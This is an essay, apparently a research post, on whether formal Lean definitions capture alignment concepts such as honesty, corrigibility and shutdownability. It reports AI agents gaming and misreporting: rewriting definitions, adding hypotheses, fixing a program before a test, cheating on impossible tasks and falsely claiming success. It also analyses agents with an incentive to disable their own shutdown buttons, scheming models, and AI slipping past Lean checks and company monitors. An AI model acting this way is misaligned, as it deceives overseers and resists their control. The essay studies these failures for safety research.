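In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max and Thomas, who both work with proof assistants, bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-written Lean proof will pass Comparator and mislead experts for at least 48 hours. For the proof to count, at least two experienced Lean programmers must have examined it in that time. The flaw could be in Lean or in the statement being proved.

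Max, who has worked in security as well as formal methods, bets that an AI will get a false result accepted. AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on Lean, and in his experience reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. He doubts that people will catch every trick. Kumar's proof would not have won Max the bet, because everyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could see the cheating.

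Thomas reviews Lean code of the kind that could hide an exploit. He expects more soundness bugs and expects AI to use them, but he thinks experts will notice. A proof that exploits a kernel bug still has to pass through the exported file, which experts can safely inspect with as many tools as they like. For instance, the malformed definition in Kumar's file causes errors when someone writes it out as ordinary source code. Thomas is less confident that experts would notice a small exploit in a very large proof, and an AI can easily write 100 million lines. He also admits that he says little about misleading statements.

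Both raise a concern about a side effect of training. A model that has learned to get past Lean's kernel and the company's monitors could probably fool many people about other things too, which might harm alignment research more than the false theorem would.

### When the AI changes the question

Most of the cases reported so far are less dramatic than Kumar's. Claude Code changed definitions for the Manifund applicant and kept adding hypotheses in Ilin's project, and an agent using Lea proved a trivial restatement instead of the real result. In a similar case outside mathematics, a team gave an early version of Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to write a test. Gemini fixed the program first, then reported that the test had passed.

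There is no sign of a hidden aim in any of these cases. Changing the question is often the easiest way to finish a task, and a training process that rewards finished tasks could encourage it. A trusted target file and Comparator would have helped with the Lean examples, but a better kernel would not have, because a proof can be valid for the altered statement.

With a trusted file, current kernels, a short list of axioms and isolated checking, an AI would need several flaws at once to pass off an invalid proof. The choice of definitions remains. Suppose researchers want to prove that an agent is honest about its actions, and this definition gets into the trusted file:

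```lean
import Mathlib

def Honest (act report : ℕ → ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ t, ∃ s, report t = act s

theorem always_honest (act : ℕ → ℕ) : Honest act (fun _ => act 0) :=
  fun _ => ⟨0, rfl⟩
```

Here `act t` is what the agent does at step t, and `report t` is what it tells its overseers it did. The definition should require `report t = act t`, but it only requires every report to describe something the agent does at *some* step. An agent can therefore do one harmless thing at step 0, report that forever, and count as honest no matter what else it does. The proof is valid and uses no axioms, so every correct kernel, including future versions of Lean's, will accept it.

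Max and Thomas recommend treating definitions as suspiciously as mathematicians treat new axioms. The comparison is apt, although a bad definition cannot make Lean inconsistent the way a bad axiom can. A bad definition can also be harder to spot, because `#print axioms` will list an unfamiliar axiom, but no command can detect that `Honest` defines honesty poorly.

A reader who overlooks 1% of accidental errors may overlook far more of the errors that an AI deliberately puts where people rarely look. One Lean user therefore writes the main statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them will at least be random.

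## How could a formal definition be shown to capture an informal concept?

A definition can be wrong even if people wrote it carefully and the Lean code matches it exactly. For example, researchers have been trying since at least 2015 to define just one part of corrigibility, that an AI should let people switch it off.

### An agent that disables its own button

Suppose researchers call an agent shutdownable if it is off whenever someone has pressed its shutdown button:

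```lean
def Shutdownable (pressed off : ℕ → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ t, pressed t → off t

theorem disabler (off : ℕ → Prop) :
    Shutdownable (fun _ => False) off :=
  fun _ h => False.elim h
```

The agent gets 10 for working and 0 for being off. There is a 1/2 chance that someone will press the button, but the agent can give up 1 to disable it beforehand. If it leaves the button alone, it expects ½·10 + ½·0 = 5. If it disables the button, it is sure to keep working and gets 10 − 1 = 9. An agent that maximizes its expected payoff will therefore disable the button, and it still counts as shutdownable. The theorem `disabler` proves that any agent whose button nobody ever presses counts as shutdownable, whatever else the agent does.

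Adding a requirement that the agent must not disable the button would not be enough. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that the agent could also talk its programmers out of pressing the button, or build another agent that has no button. They compare penalizing each of these to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They don't think it would work, because an agent that gains by staying on has a reason to search for ways to avoid shutdown that aren't penalized.

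*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) recommends a small shutdown module whose code people could verify rigorously, and adds that the rest of the system must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it. Proving the code correct would not establish this second condition, so it would leave a gap between what was proved and the informal idea of a system that people can shut down.

### Making the agent indifferent

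Soares and colleagues try to remove the incentive itself by paying the agent for shutting down after a press. The table shows what the agent in the example expects for three sizes of payment, if pressing its own button also costs 1:

| Payment for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Press it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −1 | Disables it |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | Leaves it alone |
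| 14 | 12 | 9 | 13 | Presses it |

Any shutdown reward between 8 and 12 works here. If the penalty for tampering were only 0.01, the reward would have to be between 9.98 and 10.02, so in general it has to be very close to what the agent would get for working. Too large a reward is also dangerous, because an agent that wants to be off but can't reach its button might do harm on purpose so that people press it.

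What an agent expects from working changes as it acts and learns, so no fixed payment will stay right. Soares and colleagues therefore study *utility indifference*, a technique from their co-author Stuart Armstrong. It adjusts the payment so that the agent always expects the same amount whether or not someone presses the button. They prove that until the agent sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly as if nobody will. This seems desirable because such an agent has no reason to use resources to disable the button, but the theorem also has two bad consequences.

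The agent won't make other machines obey the button, because it plans as if no one will press it. If it is writing software for heavy construction machinery, for example, it won't make even a slight extra effort to ensure that the machines stop when someone presses the button, however much damage they could do.

The agent can also gain by pressing the button itself. Suppose the agent gets 10 from working if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Nobody else presses the button, so once the arm exists, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads. An agent that plans as if the button will stay unpressed therefore expects 10 if it builds the arm, so it builds it.

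Lean could check all of these results, and it would accept the reassuring theorem as well as the two alarming ones. Someone found the flaw in the definition by thinking of the machinery and coin examples. Soares and colleagues conclude that none of their proposals meets all five of their conditions for a solution.

Researchers don't entirely agree on the five conditions. One forbids the agent to cause its shutdown button to be pressed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops this requirement, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps *should* encourage people to shut it down. Such an agent would fail the original definition but be acceptable under Thorstad's. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a third definition, which by its own account lets an agent resist shutdown for a while as long as it shuts down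 later. What "provably corrigible" means in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) therefore depends on the definition used in the proof. That paper gives the agent five objectives in strict order of priority, including deference to people and keeping the off switch accessible. It describes learning accurate measures of these objectives as the main remaining difficulty.

### How mathematicians came to agree on computation

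Mathematicians had a similar problem with computation in the 1930s, and most now consider it solved. They accept the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a step-by-step procedure can compute a function exactly when a Turing machine can. *Agent foundations* takes this success as its model.

In 1936 Alan Turing analysed what a person does when calculating on squared paper. The person can tell apart only finitely many symbols, take in only a few squares at a time and be in only finitely many states of mind. Each step changes only a little of what is on the paper. Turing argued that a simple machine could therefore carry out any such calculation.

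Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, the recursive functions of Kurt Gödel and Jacques Herbrand, and Turing's machines also turned out to define the same class of functions, though they looked quite different. In the decades since, nobody has found a procedure of the intended kind that a Turing machine can't carry out.

A proof assistant can check that the definitions of computability are equivalent, and that a machine can imitate any person calculating within the limits Turing described, but not that people who calculate have those limits. This premise mattered a great deal to Gödel, who had rejected Church's proposal but changed his mind after reading Turing's analysis. Agreement between the definitions is weaker evidence by itself, because they could all leave out the same thing.

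### Kreisel's squeezing argument

*Squeezing arguments* (Smith, 2010) uses a standard theorem to show that we can prove things about an informal concept, which people sometimes deny. Some functions, called primitive recursive, need only loops whose length is known before they start. We can list them all as f₀, f₁, f₂, … and define g(n) as fₙ(n) + 1. Anyone can compute g by following the list, but g differs from every function on it. So some computable functions are not primitive recursive, and the proof uses only the informal idea of "computable".

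One can sometimes go further and prove that an informal concept covers exactly the same cases as a formal one. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) traces the best-known argument of this kind to a 1967 paper by the logician Georg Kreisel. The informal concept is validity in virtue of form. An argument is valid in this sense if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, whatever its non-logical words mean and whatever the world is like. This is vague, because it doesn't settle which things the words may refer to, or how large an infinite collection of them may be. In Smith's version, for arguments in first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some"), there are three steps:

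1. *If an argument has a formal proof, it is valid.* Each basic rule of proof preserves truth, so a chain of them does too.
2. *If an argument is valid, it has no counterexample in the natural numbers.* A counterexample is a way of reading the words as being about numbers that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. "Some cats are black, so all cats are black" has one: read "cats" as "numbers" and "black" as "even".
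3. *If an argument has no counterexample in the natural numbers, it has a formal proof.* This follows from the usual proof of Gödel's completeness theorem.

Each property implies the next, and the last implies the first, so exactly the same arguments have all three. The vagueness of "valid" doesn't matter, because any reasonable way of making it precise has to fit between the two formal properties, which coincide.

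Lean can check all of step 3, and researchers have formalized completeness proofs in several proof assistants. Checking it would also expose that step 3 is false as stated if the language has a sign for "is the same thing as", because "there are at least two things" has no counterexample in the numbers but logic alone can't prove it. Steps 1 and 2 mention the informal concept, so a person has to accept them. The argument is convincing because these two steps are much easier to accept than the conclusion.

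Smith warns that people's everyday idea of validity is too unsettled to be the starting point for the squeezing argument. For example, it isn't clear whether "the cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" is valid, or whether everything follows from a contradiction. People first have to choose one way of making the idea more precise. Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes, who study the argument for Aristotle's syllogisms, add that people also need criteria for which formal interpretations are adequate. Smith expects other squeezing arguments to have the same limit, and thinks one can be given for computability once people have settled on the idea of a symbolic algorithm.

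A squeeze for corrigibility would need one clearly sufficient condition and one clearly necessary condition. An agent is presumably safe to switch off if it always obeys its shutdown button and nothing it does affects the button, the people near it or other machines. The necessary condition is that it obeys the button when someone presses it. An agent that disables its button meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, so the two don't coincide. Researchers would first have to agree on whether an agent may ask people to shut it down, and then find conditions that are closer together.

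### Carnap, Tarski and Lakatos

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described *explication*, in which people replace a vague concept with an exact one that does its job better. He thought the new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple, and that trying to match the old one perfectly was the wrong aim. Biologists' concept of a fish, for instance, excludes whales, which people once called fish, and allows more general laws. Lean enforces exactness and can check the theorems that make a concept fruitful, but people have to judge whether the new concept is similar enough. Departing from the old concept is riskier in safety work than in biology, because a definition of honesty might allow elegant theorems by leaving out the kinds of deception people most want to prevent.

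Alfred Tarski's work on truth in the 1930s gives a stricter test. A definition of "true" for a language is adequate if it implies, for every sentence in the language, a statement such as "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white." Any two definitions that pass must agree about every sentence, because both make it true in exactly the same circumstances. Tarski's condition is therefore like a set of test lemmas that no wrong definition can pass. Lean can check that a definition implies these statements, but people have to accept that they are the right test and that the right side of each means the same as the sentence quoted on the left. Nobody has such a list for corrigibility. The five conditions of Soares and colleagues come closest, but they use words such as "incentivize" that also need definitions.

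In *Proofs and Refutations*, Imre Lakatos described how mathematicians change definitions when they meet counterexamples. His main case is Euler's formula, which says that a polyhedron's corners minus its edges plus its faces equal 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians could declare that a hollow cube isn't a polyhedron, or find the step in the proof that fails for it and turn that step into a condition of the theorem. Lean can check the counterexample and the corrected theorem, but it can't check whether a definition of "polyhedron" captures the informal concept.

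Research on the shutdown button has followed the same pattern. *Utility indifference*, an explanation of the technique, presents another version of the utility adjustment and reports that researchers now believe this version is flawed, because of an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein. A definition that survives many attempts to break it deserves more confidence, but how much more depends on how hard and how inventively people have tried. Over a decade, a handful of researchers have tried far fewer cases than mathematicians have tried against the formal definition of computation.

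### True names

John Wentworth's essay *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) sets a standard for definitions in this field. He calls a definition the "true name" of a concept if it keeps working when someone optimizes hard against it. Most measures fail this test, as in a story he retells about a Soviet nail factory. When planners reward the factory for the number of nails it makes, it produces tiny, useless ones. When they reward it for weight instead, it produces heavy lumps.

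His example of success is about secrecy. Engineers want a device whose radio noise reveals nothing about the signals inside it, so they require zero correlation between the noise and the signals. An eavesdropper can still learn something if, for example, the signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the noise is its square. The correlation is zero, but anyone who picks up a 0 knows that the signal was 0, and on average the noise reveals 0.918 of the signal's 1.585 bits. If the engineers instead require zero mutual information, they can prove that no calculation on the noise will reveal anything about the signals.

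Wentworth's "acid test" of a true name is to show, both mathematically and by experiment, that whatever meets the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. Lean can check the mathematical proof, but people still have to say which properties they expect. `Shutdownable` fails the test because people expect a shutdownable agent to leave the button working, and an agent can meet the definition without doing so.

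A commenter on *Why Agent Foundations?* objected that nobody could confirm that a physical device has *exactly* zero mutual information. Wentworth replied that small errors aren't the problem. If a measure is always within ε of the true value, choosing the option that scores best loses at most 2ε, because that option may be overrated by ε and the best option underrated by ε. The problem is measures that are accurate in familiar cases and very inaccurate elsewhere. `Shutdownable` is one of these, since it works well only for agents that can't touch their buttons.

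Wentworth expects true names to be easy to recognize, because the same definition should turn up in many instances of a concept. Agency may be an exception. In *We are confused about agency* (2026), Wyeth compares agency to life, which takes many forms with different mechanisms, though they share some solutions and some hard limits. If he is right, several definitions of an agent may each be useful for some purpose, and researchers shouldn't expect them to be equivalent, as the definitions of computation were.

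### Which concepts can two minds share?

The theorem behind natural latents is one of the field's better arguments for a definition. Wentworth and Lorell propose that good concepts look like natural latents. To support this, they start from a property people want, that one agent's concept should translate into another's, and work out which latents guarantee it.

Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X and Y. Each of them explains the dependence between X and Y with a latent variable, but they may use different ones. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever one he uses. The theorem says that she can be sure exactly when hers is a natural latent, meaning that one can also work it out from X alone and from Y alone. With no errors, both directions of the proof are short:

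- *If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's determines it.* Once Bob's latent is known, X and Y are independent. Alice's latent can be read from X and also from Y, so the two readings are independent too. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. So once Bob's latent is known, nothing about Alice's is left uncertain.
- *If Bob's latent always determines Alice's, hers is natural.* Bob is free to use X itself as his latent, because X and Y have no remaining dependence once X is known. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X. He could also use Y, so it must be a function of Y as well.

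The theorem also allows for small errors. In the earlier coin example, if Bob's latent is the coin's exact bias, it leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often for Alice.

Lean could check all of this, but the argument would still rest on two informal premises. One is that "Bob's latent determines Alice's" is what people mean by translating a concept. The other is that the agents one cares about already agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into X and Y. The theorem also covers only latents that explain *all* the dependence between X and Y. Without that requirement, Alice's latent could be whether a gas is warmer than 20°C. Any part of the gas reveals this, so Bob's latent would determine it, but it isn't a natural latent because it leaves out how warm the gas is. Other concepts can therefore translate too, but only natural latents both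 translate and explain all the dependence between X and Y.

### Judging a definition by its consequences

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues defended their criterion for logical induction by proving that it has many consequences people would want. A logical inductor's probabilities act as prices for shares in claims, and a share pays $1 if its claim is true. The criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits at these prices.

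One consequence is that the price of each claim converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy one share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high, gaining at least 20 cents per cycle forever. Another is that the price of a claim nobody can refute does not fall towards zero. If it did, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25, another at 12.5 and so on, spending less than $1 altogether with no limit on the possible winnings. In the limit, the prices also obey the laws of probability.

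Lean could check each derivation, and people would judge whether the consequences are what good reasoning requires. Some consequences of the logical induction criterion are less welcome. A reasoner can set absurd prices for a million days and still meet the criterion if it behaves well afterwards, because traders can make only a limited profit in that time. A reasoner that started with a logical inductor's final prices and never changed them would fail the criterion. Some researchers found this troubling, since those prices seem to be the best the reasoner could reach, while others found it only puzzling. Deriving good consequences also doesn't rule out bad ones that nobody has derived yet.

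### An alignment definition that runs backwards

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalizes a classic result of decision theory in Lean and then applies it to AI alignment. The result, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns preferences between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. If an agent's preferences meet a few conditions, such as never preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, then one can assign a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. Li could compare his formalization of this result with textbooks. He splits one condition, independence, into two parts that are easier to use in Lean, and proves that together they are equivalent to the usual version.

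The alignment part isn't based on a textbook, and its claims go well beyond what the code proves. Li says he proves that reward models learned from human choices have complete and transitive preferences, meaning that they can compare any two lotteries and their preferences don't form cycles. In the code, he assumes this as an axiom, as he acknowledges in his appendix.

The axiom as printed is also false. The code calculates preferences from the learned utilities by default, but this default can be overridden, so the axiom covers models with any preferences. Suppose a dataset contains a single comparison, which prefers p to a different lottery q, and a model's only preference is p over q. The model fits the data, so the axiom implies that its preferences are complete. But completeness requires ranking p as at least as good as itself, which this model doesn't do. Lean can derive any claim from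 that contradiction. If the code always calculated preferences from utilities, no axiom would be necessary, since comparing numbers is complete and transitive.

Another function is meant to calculate an agent's utilities from its preferences. A code comment gives sample results for company shares, such as 0.85 for Apple and 0.72 for Microsoft, but the function is a placeholder that returns 0 for everything.

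The safety condition, one of two main conditions in Li's definition of an aligned AI, requires that for every lottery with some chance of catastrophe, there is a lottery the AI prefers, where "prefers" means "considers at least as good". According to the paper, this establishes "provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes", but every AI meets the condition because every lottery is at least as good as itself.

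The other condition is supposed to make the AI defer to people. In the appendix's English version, if people prefer p to everything they prefer q to, the AI should prefer p to q. The code has p and q the wrong way round in the first half. These two theorems show the effect of each condition, in simplified form:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem safety_is_free {L : Type} (pref : L → L → Prop)
    (self : ∀ p, pref p p) (Risky : L → Prop) :
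    ∀ p, Risky p → ∃ q, pref q p :=
  fun p _ => ⟨p, self p⟩

theorem opposite_defers {L : Type} (human : L → ℝ) (p q : L)
    (h : ∀ r, human p ≥ human r → human q ≥ human r) :
    -human p ≥ -human q :=
  neg_le_neg (h p le_rfl)
```

In the second theorem, `human` measures how much people like each lottery, and the AI's utility is exactly the opposite. This AI satisfies the printed condition. People prefer a cure to a plague, so whatever they consider no better than the plague, they also consider no better than the cure. The condition then requires the AI to like the plague at least as much as the cure, so an AI that shared people's preferences would fail it.

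The weak safety condition makes this mistake harder to notice. Suppose it had required a lottery that the AI *strictly* prefers, and that the outcome people like least is a catastrophe. If people's preferences are consistent, the backwards condition makes that catastrophe one of the AI's favourite outcomes, so the AI can't strictly prefer anything to it. No AI could then meet both conditions, and anyone who tried to construct an example would have found the problem.

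A simple test would also have revealed that p and q were in the wrong order. The test uses one AI that should obviously count as aligned and one that obviously shouldn't, and tries to prove in Lean that only the first satisfies the definition. It would remain useful after someone corrected the order. An AI that shares people's preferences would then satisfy the definition, but so would one that is indifferent between the cure and the plague.

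## Can AI be trusted to propose the definitions as well?

Even people who want to put alignment theory into Lean think the field lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Africa (2026) similarly argues that AI is rapidly taking over the technical work in alignment research generally, so the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. He thinks AI can help people brainstorm formalizations but can't yet judge whether they capture the right concern. In March 2026, he thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months.

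If he is right, AI that only proves given statements speeds up the smaller part of the work. Suppose a project takes ten months, with eight spent on finding definitions and two on proofs. If AI makes the proofs instant, the project still takes eight months. The saving may be larger in practice, because researchers test a definition partly by proving things from it. With fast proofs, they could try many definitions in the time they used to spend on one. But someone would still have to think of the definitions, and it is tempting to give that job to AI too.

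### Work that people judge badly

Whether AI can safely propose the definitions depends on whether people can tell a good definition from a bad one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives reasons to doubt that they can. Its four authors wrote it at the UK's AI Security Institute, and two of them, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, are also founders of Resolution.

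Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people align the next. At every step, researchers must estimate how likely the next agent is to be scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues an aim of its own. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but argue that the plan could still produce estimates that are convincing and disastrously wrong.

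The argument depends on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Experts agree on whether a crisp task has been done correctly, and proving a theorem is one of the paper's examples. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, though some are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people misjudge in consistent ways, because an AI trained on their approval will learn to make the mistakes they miss. One such task is choosing what to measure. Researchers can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they test something else, such as its honesty in an evaluation, and then decide how much they can infer from the result. Choosing a formal definition of honesty is a similar task.

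Human researchers get these judgements wrong too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI's errors would be harder to find:

1. Training favours work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors are the ones reviewers tend to miss.
2. AI makes mistakes that people don't expect. An agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, for example, and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model it is testing.
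3. Copies of a model share weights and training, so they are likely to go wrong together.
4. AI produces so much research that reviewers have to hurry.
5. Some of its arguments may be impossible for people to follow.

Their evidence from existing models is that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29%. Newer models have since replaced both, and researchers must have caught these errors to count them. The claim that AI will make serious errors that nobody catches is therefore a prediction, though a reasonable one, since whole fields of human experts have been wrong for decades. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. If alignment researchers deploy a dangerous AI by mistake,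 they may not get a similar chance to correct themselves.

Lean deals with this problem for proofs, but all five reasons still apply to an AI's definitions. A bad definition can also do more damage than a bad proof, because every theorem that uses it has the same flaw. Bowkis and colleagues similarly point out that if agents invent a faulty metric, the fault spreads to all later research that tries to improve the score.

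They also warn against treating pieces of evidence as independent when they rest on a common assumption. A shared definition is an assumption of this kind. Suppose ten machine-checked theorems use the same definition of scheming. If the definition is adequate, they reduce the chance that a new agent is scheming to 0.1%. If it is inadequate, they are irrelevant and the chance is still 50%. With a 10% chance that the definition is inadequate, the overall chance of scheming is

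0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%.

A hundred more theorems from the same definition would barely change this figure.

### Carlsmith on conceptual research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, had asked a year earlier which parts of alignment research people could evaluate well enough to automate. In some work, they only have to check whether a number, such as a benchmark score, went up. In what he calls normal science, they can run experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can only think and argue, and he considers humanity's record there much weaker.

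Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science but lists attempts to formalize agency, and the work on logical induction, as conceptual research. People could therefore evaluate the proofs in an AI's Lean theory of agents very well, but they would evaluate its definitions poorly. The distinction depends on how well people can evaluate the work, not on how much imagination it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't classify it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions.

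He is cautiously optimistic because he thinks researchers could automate the experimental work first and use it to find out how far to trust AI on the rest. For example, they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them, and see whether hearing two AIs debate the argument helps. They could also keep recent results out of an AI's training data and see whether people who don't know the subject can use the AI to reproduce them. Doing the same with recent mathematical concepts would test the ability to form definitions. These experiments assume that the AI isn't deliberately behaving well on tests and badly elsewhere.

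In the LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a commenter objected that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual work. The commenter's example was two measurements of how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, one about 1 millisecond and the other about 10. Repeating the experiments would confirm both numbers. According to the commenter, they differ because one measurement relied on the unstated and false assumption that a chemical has been reabsorbed once it has left the gap between two nerve cells. Carlsmith agreed that someone has to think of this explanation, but replied that an experiment could probably test it once an AI had suggested it.

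The commenter was more worried about ideas that the AI doesn't suggest. As with AI audits of Lean statements, people can usually check a gap that the AI reports in a paper, but not its claim that nothing is missing. So it is easier to trust AI to criticize definitions than to approve them.

Another commenter thought the only distinction that mattered was between progress that is easy to verify and progress that is hard to verify. In biology, people with good judgement often see the answer early and then collect evidence until everyone else has to agree. Philosophers can't do this, so bad ideas survive in philosophy. Carlsmith accepted the distinction, but he thinks experiments and formal methods are among the main things that make progress easy to verify. It remains an open question how much of the work of judging definitions can be turned into experiments or proofs.

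### How good is AI at forming concepts?

Programs have been inventing mathematical concepts for decades. *Generative Logic* (2025) describes an early program called AM, which started with about 100 concepts from set theory and 250 rules of thumb. It defined the natural numbers and the primes, and conjectured that every number has a unique factorization into primes. A later program, HR, also searched for counterexamples and passed its conjectures to an automatic prover.

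Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined similar steps with machine learning in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*. They based their test on Euler's formula for polyhedra, Lakatos's main case. A solid shaped like a picture frame is another counterexample, because its corners minus its edges plus its faces give 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 instead of 2. Mathematicians eventually explained such cases with homology, which uses algebra to count holes. Homology gives the same total as b₀ − b₁ + b₂, where b₀ is the number of separate pieces, b₁ is twice the number of holes, and b₂ is 1 for a surface like this. For the picture frame, that is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

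The system started from data about surfaces and some linear algebra, and recovered both ways of calculating the total and the link between them. Experiments that removed parts of the system suggested that it needed to combine conjecturing, doubting and proving. But the researchers had chosen a problem whose answer they knew, and they supplied the data as tables of which edges belong to which triangles and which corners belong to which edges. The definition of homology uses exactly these tables, and nobody knows what the equivalent tables would be for corrigibility.

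More recently, LaHue, Burr and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model proposes conjectures. In *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?*, they hid 61 theorems from 12 papers and gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro a summary of each theorem's setting, including the definitions. An AI judge gave the model's conjectures an average of 0.93 out of 1 for quality but only 0.61 for agreement with the hidden theorem. The conjectures were usually sensible but often differed from the mathematicians' theorems. When the model was given only the main mathematical objects, agreement fell to 0.46. Even the 0.61 may be too high, because an audit found possible hints about the theorem in 58 of the 61 summaries. In every case, people had already chosen the objects and definitions.

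Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, had Claude Opus 5.5 propose conjectures that build on 30 existing papers. In one version of the task, a guided agent first mapped how related theorems had developed from one another. Three AI judges preferred its conjectures to an unguided agent's in 50 of 90 comparisons, and preferred the unguided agent's in 29. A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers, and didn't know which agent was which, preferred the guided agent's conjectures for eight of them. The AI judges found the guided agent's conjectures more significant but less plausible. Both agents were AI, so the experiment doesn't show how their conjectures compare with a mathematician's. Nobody has yet proved any of the conjectures.

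Developing a theory also involves choosing among conjectures. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) tried to predict which theorems Mathlib's contributors list as main results, using features such as the length of the statement and the range of subjects its proof uses. Given one listed and one unlisted theorem from the same subject, the predictions ranked the listed one higher 78% of the time, or 81% with an AI judge's help. Such predictions could keep an AI from overwhelming people with trivial results. They wouldn't help people detect a bad definition of corrigibility, because a bad definition could still lead to interesting theorems with long statements and wide-ranging proofs.

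Gangloff also remarks that AI's mathematical successes of 2026 came within a relatively fixed framework of concepts and pursued fixed goals. The Riemann proof, which appeared a few weeks later, fits this description because it answered an old question. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems solved seven of ten unpublished research problems in June. They consider finding conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing AI on it.

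*AutoformBench* (2026) is probably the closest large test of this question. In it, AI has to build the definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks before it can prove a given theorem. Success on its 341 tasks depended more on this ability than on the area of mathematics. But the AI is still translating concepts that mathematicians have already worked out.

AI does much better when people supply a measure of success. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models. For deception, their best method beat the ideas of experienced researchers. The agents could compare their ideas on a safety benchmark, but no such benchmark exists for definitions of agency. Hardly anyone has tested how well AI invents definitions for alignment, so the evidence doesn't show that it is bad at this.

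### Testing a definition against a list

People can judge an AI's definition more easily if it comes with results they can check. They could first list the properties a good definition should have. The AI would then propose candidates, prove in Lean which properties each one has, and look for counterexamples. If every candidate failed, it could try to prove that no definition has all the properties.

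Take the question of how quickly an agent must switch off to count as obedient. Three requirements seem reasonable:

- An agent that switches off at once counts as obedient.
- An agent that waits a million steps doesn't.
- One extra step of delay never makes the difference, since a step may last only a millisecond.

Here are four candidates:

| An agent is obedient if it switches off… | At once counts | A million steps doesn't count | One extra step never matters |
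|---|---|---|---|
| at any later time | yes | no | yes |
| at once | yes | yes | no |
| within 100 steps | yes | yes | no |
| (no agent is ever obedient) | no | yes | yes |

Each candidate fails one requirement, and a short proof shows that every other candidate would as well. In the code, `Obeys d` means that an agent with a delay of d steps counts as obedient:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem no_definition (Obeys : ℕ → Prop)
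    (at_once : Obeys 0)
    (too_late : ¬ Obeys 1000000)
    (one_more : ∀ d, Obeys d → Obeys (d + 1)) : False := by
  have always : ∀ d, Obeys d := by
    intro d
    induction d with
    | zero => exact at_once
    | succ k ih => exact one_more k ih
  exact too_late (always 1000000)
```

If a delay of 0 is acceptable and one more step never matters, then delays of 1, 2, 3 and even a million are acceptable. Philosophers call this the paradox of the heap. The proof saves people from searching for a definition that can't exist, but they still have to decide which requirement to give up. Here it would be the third, that one more step never matters, because any usable definition needs a cut-off.

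A similar proof about the shutdown button would be valuable. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all five of their conditions, but one may still exist. An impossibility proof would end the search, and a definition that met all five conditions would give people something specific to criticize.

Current AI seems well suited to looking for counterexamples. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), GPT models attempted 200 conjectures sampled from a larger collection and proposed counterexamples to 70 of them and proofs of 55. Of these 125 answers, 84% passed a review by AI. Some of the counterexamples worked only because the conjecture's author had forgotten to state a hypothesis. Such counterexamples offer little new mathematics, but they are useful for testing a definition because they can reveal missing conditions.

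### When the list is wrong

Suppose people drop the third requirement and accept "within 100 steps". An agent could then switch off after one step and switch back on after two. This agent would meet the definition and both remaining requirements, although no one would call it obedient. The list covered only delays, so it could not rule this agent out.

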